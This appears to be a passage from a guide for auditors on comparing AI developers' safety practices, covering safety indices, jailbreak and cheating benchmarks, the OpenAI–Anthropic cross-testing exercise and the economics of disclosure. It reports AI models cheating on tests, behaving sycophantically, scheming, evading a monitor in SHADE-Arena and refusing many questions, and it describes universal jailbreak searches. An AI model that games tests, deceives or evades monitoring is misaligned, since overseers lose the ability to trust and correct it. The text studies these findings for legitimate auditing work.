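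The index and SaferAI's ratings are not independent opinions on safety frameworks, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators for that domain and drew on its evidence. The institute's own panel did the scoring, but it may well have missed any passage in a framework that SaferAI overlooked.

Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index's approach did not suit the way it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The complaint has some merit, because Mistral releases open models and one indicator is whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training, which is much harder once they have the weights. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework.

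Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower and measures how much companies disclose. The latest edition, described in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own flagship models. The Stanford team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). IBM scored highest, with 95, and Midjourney, which makes image generators, scored lowest, with 14 (AIgazine, *IBM Hits 95 on AI Transparency Index While Industry Average Drops*).

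Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the results, and FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40. The fall is weak evidence that companies have become more secretive, though they may well have, because the Stanford team had made several indicators harder to satisfy and had added four companies, including Midjourney. An auditor should compare scores on individual indicators that did not change, for companies that appear in both editions. Even then, the results concern models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since superseded. Many of the indicators also have little to do with safety practices, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its safeguards work.

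### Testing rivals' released models

The AI Safety Index has a similar limit. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the index's scores do not certify how safely a model performs in production. An auditor can test that by buying access to a rival's released model, as any customer can. The result earns the grade of direct test, and the rival does not have to prepare anything or know about the test.

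*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from the security nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a comparison of four leading models, tested under identical conditions in five areas of risk, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area. It combined over 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model.

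The search found a universal jailbreak for about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. Experts guided most of the successful attacks, so a less skilled auditor running a similar test could have rated Grok and Gemini as much safer than they were. The results for the other two models show only that they withstood this set of attacks. FAR.AI describes its standard as a floor.

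Other testers have compared how models behave when nobody is attacking them. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take illegitimate shortcuts, such as finding a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives the rate as 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, a co-creator of the benchmark, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduces cheating, so an auditor should test with and without one. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports similarly large differences between models acting as autonomous agents, with open-weight models performing worst.

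An auditor can use these tests to check a claim like OpenAI's that it remains more protective than another developer, at least for safeguards that affect a public product. The tests reveal much less about how the developer produced the behavior. If Gemini refuses a request, the auditor can't tell whether Google DeepMind trained the model to refuse or put a filter in front of it. The tests also don't show how well the company protects its weights or what its staff do with unreleased models. Testing from a single account may also miss safeguards that work across many conversations, such as the monitoring that leads a company to ban a persistent attacker.

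Terms of service restrict such tests further. Developers commonly forbid customers to use a product's output to build a competing model or to bypass its safeguards, which is what a jailbreak test attempts. A developer can close the account of anyone who breaks these rules, and might do so more readily if it learned that a competitor was paying for the work. The auditor should read each product's current terms and get written permission before attempting attacks, although a developer that knows about a test can prepare for it. Some developers run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws and may permit certain attacks. Open models are easier to test because the auditor can run them on its own computers and only has to comply with their licence. However, it will miss any safeguards that the developer adds to its hosted version.

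### Whether the scores measure conduct

The main objection to ratings based on documents is that they reward companies for writing things down. A developer with excellent security and a small communications team could score below one with weak security and a large communications team. The Future of Life Institute largely accepts this objection, acknowledging that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

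The index's Information Sharing domain gives companies credit for disclosure itself, including for answering the institute's own survey. The top four companies stay in the same order if that domain is excluded and the published letter grades in the other five are converted to numbers and averaged. This is only mildly reassuring, since much of the evidence in those domains also comes from what companies chose to publish.

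The direct tests are a better check because they don't depend on disclosure, and they partly agree with the index. Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest scores, and their models withstood FAR.AI's attacks, while xAI has one of the lowest scores and its model was the cheapest to break. Google DeepMind fits less well. Its score of 2.01 is close to OpenAI's and more than three times xAI's, but FAR.AI broke Gemini's safeguards for under $300, and Gemini cheated on CheatBench almost as often as Grok. Meta scored much lower than Google DeepMind but had the second-lowest cheating rate. Two tests are too few to show how reliable the index is, and neither covers governance or weight security. Still, an auditor who used the index to predict how Google's safeguards would perform would have been badly wrong.

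Defenders of the ratings can reply that outsiders cannot rely on a practice that nobody has disclosed. A company can abandon a private commitment to pause development without anyone noticing. Outsiders can see changes to a published commitment, which is why Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) could report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened theirs. This reply seems right for a customer or legislator deciding how much to trust a company. They have good reason to give an undisclosed safeguard no credit, and that gives the company a reason to disclose it.

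The reply works less well in an audit, where the comparison affects how the client looks. If the auditor scores a rival's silence as zero, the client appears to exceed industry practice only because the auditor can inspect its records. The error matters most when the client uses a marginal risk argument to relax its safeguards. An auditor can fairly use the ratings to compare companies' public commitments, provided it records undisclosed practices as unknown.

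## Asking competitors for data voluntarily

An auditor can ask the audited developer's competitors directly about practices they have not published. Competitors do not have to reply, so the request has to be easy to answer and open about its purpose. It also has to be fair, because the auditor will compare them with the company that pays the auditor's fees. In the invented example, the auditor of developer D wrote to five competitors. A, B and C replied, but E and F did not.

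### Making the request

The auditor should settle the list of comparators before seeing any figures. D's 80% is second to C's 90%, so an auditor who dropped C after reading the replies could rank D first. A written selection rule, dated and kept in the audit file, makes this easy to spot. The Future of Life Institute chose the nine companies in its July 2026 index partly from a leaderboard of model performance dated 11 April, and e-mailed its survey on 20 April. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model in the top ten, and it published the reason. D may suggest names, but the auditor should choose, and should include companies that seem unlikely to answer, since leaving them out would hide their refusals.

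The auditor should usually send the request to the person responsible for the company's safety framework, who knows the facts, and copy the legal department, which can approve their release. A request sent to a press office may never reach anyone who can answer it. The auditor should write directly and keep the replies away from D's staff, partly because competition law limits what rivals may tell each other.

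The letter should name D as the client, if D agrees, and state the claim the auditor is testing. It should also explain who will see the reply, whether the published audit will name the rival, and how long the auditor will keep the data. An auditor might get more replies by not mentioning that a competitor is paying for the work, but a rival that found out later would have good reason to refuse the next request.

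The questionnaire should be short. The Future of Life Institute says its survey has 35 questions, though the contents page lists 34: sixteen on whistleblowing policies, six on outside testing before release, three on internal deployment, and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. D's auditor is testing one claim about outside tests, so the fields set out earlier and one open question should be enough. To save each rival's staff some work, the auditor can also fill in what the company has already published and ask it to confirm or correct the entries. The institute publishes all its survey responses in full, which makes them easy to copy into the questionnaire.

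In its 2026 survey, the institute began asking companies to describe their financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependency for each outside evaluator. The question is worth copying because D's auditor could then count every outside test and apply its own definition of independence, instead of relying on each company's.

The auditor should send every company, including D, the same form on the same day with the same deadline. The institute kept collecting evidence for just over six weeks after it e-mailed its survey. A similar period seems reasonable for a rival that has to find old test records and get its lawyers' approval. The auditor should also send at least one reminder.

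Before finishing the report, the auditor should send each company the entry about itself and invite it to correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving an audited company a structured opportunity to correct errors without letting it influence the conclusions. A competitor included for comparison deserves the same opportunity, since it didn't ask to be in the report. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports that the two companies took a similar step when they tested each other's models, exchanging results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings.

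Suppose A first reports outside tests of 6 of its 10 major releases, then adds two more after reviewing its entry. Its share would rise from 60% to 80%, the same as D's. The auditor should ask for the dates of the two added tests, keep both figures on file, and explain the change in the report. It should not show A the other companies' figures at this stage, because A could then work out how many more tests it would have to claim to match them.

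The corrected replies are still graded as private self-reports. A company can support a single answer by attaching a document, such as the dated first page of a tester's report, but the document is evidence only for the release it covers. If a company lets the auditor publish its answers, they become public statements.

E and F need entries too, and "no data" is too vague because E may never have opened the message, while F may have taken legal advice and declined. The auditor should record whom it contacted and when, how many reminders it sent, and whether the company ignored the request, refused it, answered only in part, or offered terms the auditor couldn't accept. If the company gave a reason, the entry should quote it. The Future of Life Institute names the companies that do not answer its survey. An auditor who plans to do the same should tell companies so in the first letter.

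### What a competitor can hand over

At minimum, a comparator could answer a questionnaire. It could also share a report that its own auditor has already written, or let D's auditor read some documents and interview staff.

| What the comparator provides | What it costs the comparator | What D's auditor can check | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to a questionnaire | Some staff time and legal review | Whether the answers agree with published documents | Private self-report |
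| An existing report by its own auditor | Little extra work, but the report may contain secrets | The scope, methods and findings of someone who had access | Third-party attestation |
| Limited access to documents or staff | Staff time, supervision and a greater risk of leaks | Original records behind some of the answers | Direct test for what the auditor inspects, private self-report for the rest |

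Companies have a well-established way of sharing information security audits with outsiders. A company that handles its customers' data hires an independent accounting firm to examine its controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The firm presents its findings in a SOC 2 report. The examination always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report gives the firm's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months, and lists the firm's tests and any failures it found.

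The company can then show that one report to hundreds of current and prospective customers who agree to keep it confidential. A hospital choosing a cloud provider, for example, can read which controls the accountant tested and which failed, without hiring the accountant or visiting the provider.

C could share a report on its outside testing with D's auditor in the same way. The auditor would learn much more than it could from C's answer of 90%, and C would not have to let anyone new into its offices. But a hospital can switch providers if one refuses to show its SOC 2 report, whereas D's auditor isn't buying anything from C. SOC 2 reports also follow common criteria, which AI testing lacks. The Frontier Model Forum says that its member firms often differ in what they want from outside assessments and how they approach them, and that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare.

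AI developers that sell to businesses often have SOC 2 reports, which D's auditor could ask to see. These reports may be useful evidence about general security. But the company decides which systems the examination covers, so a report on the systems that hold customer data may leave out the protection of model weights. It also would not cover tests of dangerous capabilities.

The weight of a report on AI safety itself depends largely on what the rival's assessor did. The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to confirm a developer's own tests. In replication, the assessor reruns the tests, which can reveal errors in how the developer ran them. A methodology review checks whether the tests measure the right thing, but cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs them. A holistic review examines the argument from the test results to the claim that a model is safe. Any of these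 might appear in a document titled "independent assessment", so D's auditor should ask which one it is reading before grading it as third-party attestation.

More of these reports should appear soon. In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. OpenAI has since announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, these organizations may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. Apollo will study whether selected OpenAI models, some unreleased, could covertly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for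 gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after training.

OpenAI expects to make reports from this work public. An auditor hired by one of its rivals could read them, then ask OpenAI for the details it had removed, since the assessors may not be free to share them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. OpenAI told Reuters that its evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions, which would at least let the rival's auditor know when to ask for more. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted audit reports to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, but they don't include competitors' auditors.

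Original records would give the auditor the best evidence, even if it saw only a few of them. C claims that outsiders tested nine of its ten major releases before launch. Suppose C lets D's auditor pick three of those nine at random and read the test reports. If C had wrongly counted four of the nine, there would be only a 12% chance that all three reports looked fine. If it had wrongly counted just one, the chance would be 67%. A small sample can expose a gross exaggeration but will often miss a single mistake, which would be enough to erase C's lead of one tested release over D.

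The auditor should choose the sample itself, because C would offer its best reports. An interview with the employee who arranged the tests could then clear up questions the documents leave open, such as whether a tester stopped early. Such access may become harder to arrange. Reuters reports that developers and evaluators have discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If D's auditor were embedded at D, such a rule could keep it out of C even if C were willing to admit it.

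### Who answers the AI Safety Index survey

AI developers have answered outside surveys, tested each other's models and agreed to warn each other of dangers. As far as the public record shows, none of this has given an auditor hired by one developer verified data on a rival's internal practices. METR's report on four companies in early 2026 came closer, but METR was assessing all four rather than working for one of them.

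The third edition of the AI Safety Index, published in December 2025, covered eight companies, and Fortune (2025) reported that five of them submitted survey responses. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), described five companies as taking part "for the first time". Some of the companies had answered before, so this probably means that no earlier survey had drawn as many as five replies.

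The fourth edition, in July 2026, covered nine companies and again received five replies, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. The response rate fell from 63% to 56%. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not reply. Because xAI had replied in December, at least one of the five companies that replied in July had not done so in December. A company that refuses once may reply later, so an auditor has good reason to ask again at the next audit.

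Both editions of the survey had the same number of questions on each topic, and nearly half the questions in each were about whistleblowing. The six questions on outside testing and the three on internal deployment are the most useful to D's auditor. The auditor can quote the companies' answers, but only as public statements.

The four companies that did not answer the survey in July also had the four lowest overall scores. This is partly circular, because answering it is one of the index's indicators and the answers supply evidence for others. Even so, an auditor who compares D only with companies that answer surveys may leave out the weakest performers, which could make D look worse than it would against the whole industry.

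### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of the safety filters outside its own models so that they wouldn't interrupt the tests. An auditor buying ordinary access, as described in the previous section, would not have these filters relaxed.

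Both companies looked for harmful things a model might try to do, rather than how likely it was to do them in everyday use. Much of Anthropic's evidence came from a Claude model that held thousands of long simulated conversations with the models being tested. Another Claude model scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging.

Bowman and colleagues found o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved worse, especially in how readily they helped simulated users with harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with users or praise for them.

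OpenAI (2025) reported that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of questions, which avoided many errors but made them less useful. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, in which a model deceives people in pursuit of a goal.

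A company testing its main rival has a reason to find fault, so results that favour the rival, such as Anthropic's praise for o3, deserve extra weight. OpenAI's finding that Claude models slightly outperformed o3 when instructions conflicted deserves less, because OpenAI's testers had found the prompts by attacking particular models and then reused them word for word on others. Claude may have had weaknesses that those prompts did not reach, as OpenAI acknowledges.

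Anthropic's testing software put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. In many tests, the models had to use software tools by writing commands in ordinary text instead of using the function built into OpenAI's API. Bowman and colleagues say this arrangement almost certainly caused the clear errors that GPT-4o and o3 made in about 6% of all transcripts. The software also did not carry the models' hidden reasoning over from one turn to the next.

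The missing reasoning mattered most in a test called SHADE-Arena, in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's, so they appeared riskier on the raw figures. But Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to how well the models worked with Anthropic's tools. An auditor who ranked the models' safety by the raw figures would have been measuring the effect of those tools as well as the models.

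Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claimed to offer a precise comparison, and both cited their greater familiarity with their own models. Anthropic left out o3-pro because it did not work with the interface that Anthropic's tools best supported. The results were also soon out of date. By the time they were published, OpenAI had released GPT-5, and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1 and found significant progress on misuse.

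For D's auditor, results like these are third-party attestations about how particular public models behaved in mid-2025. They don't show how either company secured its weights, how its staff used unreleased models, or how it decided that a model was safe to release. A cross-test could in principle cover some of this, but each company would have to give its competitor much more access. OpenAI called the tests straightforward to run, but Bowman and colleagues wrote that this kind of coordination required "substantial logistical investment" and would remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They thought that publishing test materials for anyone to use might work better at scale.

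OpenAI and Anthropic considered testing each other's models again in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported the talks in September. According to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, the two companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier that year. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. The proposal was more formal than the 2025 exercise but hardly wider in scope.

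Reports conflict on what happened next. On 22 September, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as continuing. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons. This is weak evidence because Ehsan relied on a podcast's summary of the coverage, but The Information's own headline also referred to the near-agreement in the past tense. Neither company appears to have announced a signed deal.

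### What members of the Frontier Model Forum share

The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The agreement covers vulnerabilities in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse or attack them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. A member that discovers a new jailbreak, for example, can warn the others before attackers try it on their models.

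Warnings like these could improve safety across the industry without showing D's auditor how often any company commissions outside tests. The agreement is between the members, so an auditor hired by one of them is not a party to it. If D were a member, it could presumably show its auditor the warnings it had sent, but passing on those it had received would probably require the other members' consent. The auditor could still check, from inside D, whether D acts on the warnings it receives and how quickly.

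In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Such a body could settle what counts as an outside test or a major release, which would leave D's auditor with less to define and argue about. Companies could still leave the auditor's form unanswered, as E and F did.

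## Why rival developers share or refuse

A, B, C, E and F had no obligation to answer D's auditor. A, B and C replied anyway, while E and F ignored the form and lost little by doing so. A comparator decides based on what it expects to gain and lose, and an auditor who understands those expectations can sometimes change them.

### What a comparator stands to gain and lose

The simplest reason for a rival to share its data is that the data makes it look good. C's 90% beats D's 80%, and readers may find that ranking more convincing in a report by D's auditor than in C's own publicity, because an auditor working for D has no obvious reason to flatter C.

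Customers and insurers may also start asking for evidence. Kahn's (2026) *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* describes the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers. Its founder, Miles Brundage, expects that large businesses may demand audits of the models they buy, and that insurers may make audits a condition of cover. Investors may want audits too, and Kahn adds that if a developer is publicly traded, shareholders could sue it for neglecting audits after a failure that hurt the share price. These are predictions, some of them from an advocate of auditing, and they concern audits of the developer itself. But a developer that has already assembled its test records for an insurer can answer D's auditor with little extra work.

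A company that replies can also influence the questions. If B explains why it regards paid testers as independent, the auditor may change the definition in the next form, and other auditors may copy the new definition. B might also get something in return, such as a summary of how it compares with its competitors. And if voluntary comparison works well enough, legislators may see less need for a law, although E and F would benefit from that too.

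However, the company has to spend staff time on the reply, and it may give away its methods. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, a paper on what managers choose to reveal, defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. C's count of tested releases probably does not meet that definition, but the techniques its testers used may, because a competitor could copy them. A very low count could also be proprietary if customers would leave on seeing it.

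The company's lawyers will also worry that a wrong answer could become evidence in a lawsuit, or that a correct one could contradict something the company told its investors. Even a flawless answer may put the company at the bottom of a ranking or show a rival where its own practices need to improve.

As Brundage and colleagues point out, companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential acquirers and the security specialists who test their defences. So secrecy alone can't explain a refusal. Those outsiders work for the company or may buy it, whereas D's auditor works for a competitor.

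### How silence becomes bad news

According to a well-known economic argument, a company should answer anyway, because people will assume the worst if it doesn't. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples," buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller's best policy is therefore to state the true number, even without competitors.

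Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for what it calls a persuasion game, in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. The party could be a salesman facing a customer or a firm facing its regulator. If communication costs nothing and the decision-maker can detect any withholding, the decision-maker's best response is "extreme skepticism", and the interested party then does best to disclose everything.

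A hypothetical example shows how disclosure spreads. Five firms, separate from D and its rivals, have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each knows its own score and can prove it. The audience knows the five scores but not which firm has which, so it assigns every silent firm the average score of the silent group. Each firm wants to maximize the score the audience assigns it, minus any cost of disclosure.

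Suppose disclosure is free and all five firms start out silent. The audience assumes each has the average score, 60, so the firms at 80 and 100 disclose. The average of the remaining three is 40, so the firm at 60 discloses. The average then falls to 30, and the firm at 40 discloses too. Only the firm at 20 is still silent, so the audience can infer its score exactly.

This process stops early when disclosing itself reduces what a firm receives. If disclosing takes away 15 points, the firm at 40 would end up with 25, so it stays silent and receives 30. If disclosing takes away 25 points, the firm at 60 would end up with 35, so it stays silent and receives 40.

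| Cost of disclosing | Firms that disclose, in order | Firms that stay silent | Score the audience gives each silent firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 and 100, then 60, then 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 15 | 80 and 100, then 60 | 20 and 40 | 30 |
| 25 | 100, then 80 | 20, 40 and 60 | 40 |

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia worked out the general version in 1983. As Richarson (2001) summarises it in *Discretionary Disclosure*, a firm discloses only if its news is better than some threshold, and the threshold rises with the cost of disclosure. When a firm stays silent, the audience can't tell whether it is bad or is middling and found disclosure too costly. A short form helps D's auditor because it lowers the cost, and therefore the threshold. In the example, cutting the cost from 25 points to 15 leads the firm at 60 to disclose.

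Richarson also describes Verrecchia's later result that firms disclose more readily when the information is more precise, because withholding precise information harms them more. This favours narrow questions with exact definitions over broad ones about a company's approach to safety.

Managers may withhold information even when disclosing it would not hurt the firm's earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offers two theories of why. One is that the audience doesn't know whether the managers have the information, so it can't tell a firm hiding bad news from a firm with no news.

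Suppose ten firms have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, with two firms at each score. In each pair, one firm has measured its safety and the other has not, and outsiders can't tell which is which. The measured firms at 60, 80 and 100 disclose. The silent group then consists of the five unmeasured firms, which average 60, and the measured firms at 20 and 40. Its average is about 51, so the measured firm at 40 gains about 11 points by staying silent. If nine in ten firms had measured their scores, the silent group's average would fall below 40, and the measured firms at 40 would disclose too.

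*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes a related point about witnesses, whose listeners may be unsure of both the facts and how much the witness knows. D's auditor should therefore ask for information that the rival plainly has. A developer must know how many models it released and which outside testers it hired, so a blank in those fields looks bad. But it may never have measured how much harm a particular safeguard prevents, so a blank there means much less.

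### Where the argument fails for AI developers

AI developers also differ from Grossman's apple seller in that their claims are harder to check. Grossman assumes that anyone can verify the seller's statement afterwards for free, as a buyer can by opening the box. He contrasts this with a doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. Many claims about AI safety are similarly vague. C's claim that outsiders tested nine of its ten major releases is precise, but D's auditor still can't check it without C's help. If companies can exaggerate without getting caught, a good answer proves less, and honest companies gain less by giving one.

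Milgrom's condition that the audience can detect withholding is, in principle, easier to meet when a company fills in the auditor's form than when it writes its own system card. An empty field on the form is visible to everyone, whereas readers may not notice that a system card omits a topic. But the company can still answer an open question with a flattering example, and nobody will know about the others.

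The example also ranks all firms on one scale, but real developers can be good at one thing and poor at another. Google DeepMind, for instance, ranked third in the AI Safety Index, yet its released model failed to withstand low-effort attacks. Such a company might gladly answer questions about governance and ignore those about jailbreaks. Its silence might suggest weak defenses against jailbreaks, but not weak safety practices overall.

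Disclosure costs also vary between firms, and the best firm may lose the most by disclosing. Suppose the firm at 100 owes its score to a secret technique, so it would lose 50 points by disclosing, while the others would still lose 15. Starting again from general silence, only the firm at 80 discloses. The other four average 55, and none of them would gain by disclosing. The strongest firm's silence raises the average credited to the weakest. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) studies firms that face both a fixed cost of disclosure and an opponent who can use what they reveal. In that model, full disclosure never occurs when both are present. AI developers face both, since competitors read everything they publish.

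The weakest assumption may be that the audience reacts. Buyers in Grossman's example refuse to pay for apples that the seller won't mention. E's customers may never hear of D's audit, and those who do may care more about price and performance. Some developers have hardly any customers. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence Inc. as one that does not prioritise releasing products, and they warn that others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners.

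The Future of Life Institute's survey loosely fits the theory, since the four companies that did not answer in July 2026 had the lowest scores. But Alibaba Cloud, one of those four, scored 0.87, and Z.ai, which answered, scored 0.88, so something other than fear of a bad result must explain why only Z.ai answered.

### When a competitor's policy depends on the answer

Some of the companies that could learn from a developer's reply to an auditor have promised to act on what they learn about rivals, which gives the developer further reasons to share or refuse. The reasons given here are inferences from the text of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, and there is no evidence that any company has answered or ignored an auditor because of them.

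A rival with strong safeguards could use Anthropic's policy to constrain Anthropic. If every relevant competitor proves that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic has to match them, delaying its own models if necessary. The rivals gain time, and the public gets better protection. But if three rivals have strong safeguards and only two publish the proof, those two have disclosed their practices and Anthropic still has no duty to match them. The third can trigger that duty by publishing, but might prefer to keep its secrets.

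For a single safeguard, evidence from one rival is enough to oblige Anthropic to try to catch up. The public benefits, but the rival may lose an advantage it paid to develop. The rival also has to reveal roughly what the safeguard costs so that Anthropic can tell whether its commitment applies. A rival that markets itself on safety may therefore publish its results but keep its method private.

A rival's incentive to share capability data depends on how far it is from building a highly capable model. Anthropic has promised to delay as needed when it has a clear lead and no strong argument for safety, so a rival that is far behind could help slow Anthropic down by proving it, provided the other competitors are behind as well. A rival that is close gains nothing under this commitment by sharing, because Anthropic has no duty to delay whether the rival proves it is close or stays silent. Few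 companies want to tell investors how far behind they are, so a rival that is behind would prefer to tell an auditor in confidence.

Disclosure can do harm when a developer's safeguards are weak. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape has changed before it relaxes its requirements because of a poorly protected rival. A rival that admits to weak safeguards provides some of that confirmation. The admission damages the rival's reputation and may save OpenAI money, and the public could end up with two less protected models instead of one.

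| What the comparator proves | What the audited developer must or may do | Who gains from the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| It has strong safeguards, as do all other relevant rivals | Anthropic must match or exceed them, and delay as needed | The rivals and the public |
| It has one clearly better safeguard at similar cost | Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it | The public, and Anthropic if the safeguard is useful to it |
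| It is far from a highly capable model, as are all other rivals | Anthropic must delay as needed until it can argue that risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead | Rivals trying to catch up, and the public if the time improves safety |
| It released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may relax its own requirements, on conditions | OpenAI |
| Its safeguards are comparable to OpenAI's | OpenAI cannot use this rival as grounds to relax | The comparator and the public |

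Under OpenAI's clause, a rival with weak safety practices that doesn't disclose them withholds evidence OpenAI needs. Under Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors, the condition is unmet whether a rival stays silent or is shown to be weak. A weak rival therefore has no reason to disclose its practices under either policy, while a strong one usually has some reason to do so.

These incentives also affect the client. A developer that wants to relax its safeguards benefits when its auditor finds rivals with weak ones, while a developer that has a duty to match rivals with strong safeguards benefits if its auditor doesn't find any. The auditor should search equally hard for both kinds of evidence and tell each comparator which claim its answer will help to test. Some companies with weak safeguards may not reply as a result.

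The effect of these policies is easy to overstate, because both are voluntary, the companies can revise them, and Anthropic judges for itself whether its scenarios apply. A rival's lawyers would probably give more weight to the risk of a lawsuit than to a small chance of delaying Anthropic.

### Free-riding

Even when every developer would benefit from sharing, each may leave it to the others. Anthropic rewrote its policy because of a similar "collective action problem" over the burden of caution.

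When disclosure also benefits companies that did not contribute, each company has an incentive to leave it to the others. Suppose five developers hope that good voluntary data will spare them a burdensome law. Each reply to an auditor gives all five developers 5 points, but the company that sends it loses 15. If all five reply, each gains 25 points and loses 15, for a net gain of 10. A company that stays silent while the other four reply gains 20. Whatever the others do, replying leaves a company 10 points worse off than staying silent, so no company would reply just to avoid the law.

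Reputation discourages some free-riding, because much of the credit for a good result goes to the company that disclosed it. But Brundage and colleagues note that an incident at a weak developer can reflect badly on the whole industry, so careful companies may still be harmed by the failures of one that discloses nothing.

Some free-riding also benefits others. If C publishes a better way to block requests for help with biological weapons and E copies it without giving anything in return, E's users are safer. An auditor trying to get E to answer a questionnaire should be careful not to discourage this kind of sharing.

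### Giving rivals a reason to answer

The easiest remedy is reciprocity, because the auditor and its client can offer it themselves. D could promise to answer the same form whenever a comparator's auditor sends one, and the auditor could give the companies that reply a fuller summary of the results than it publishes. In the example with a cost of 15 points, the firm at 40 is 5 points short of wanting to disclose, so a summary worth 6 points would persuade it.

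Reciprocity conflicts with openness, because the more of the comparison the auditor publishes, the less it can reserve for contributors. A company that expects to come last may also not want the summary at all. D's promise to reply in future avoids the conflict with openness, and it would also show that D is willing to accept the scrutiny it asks of others.

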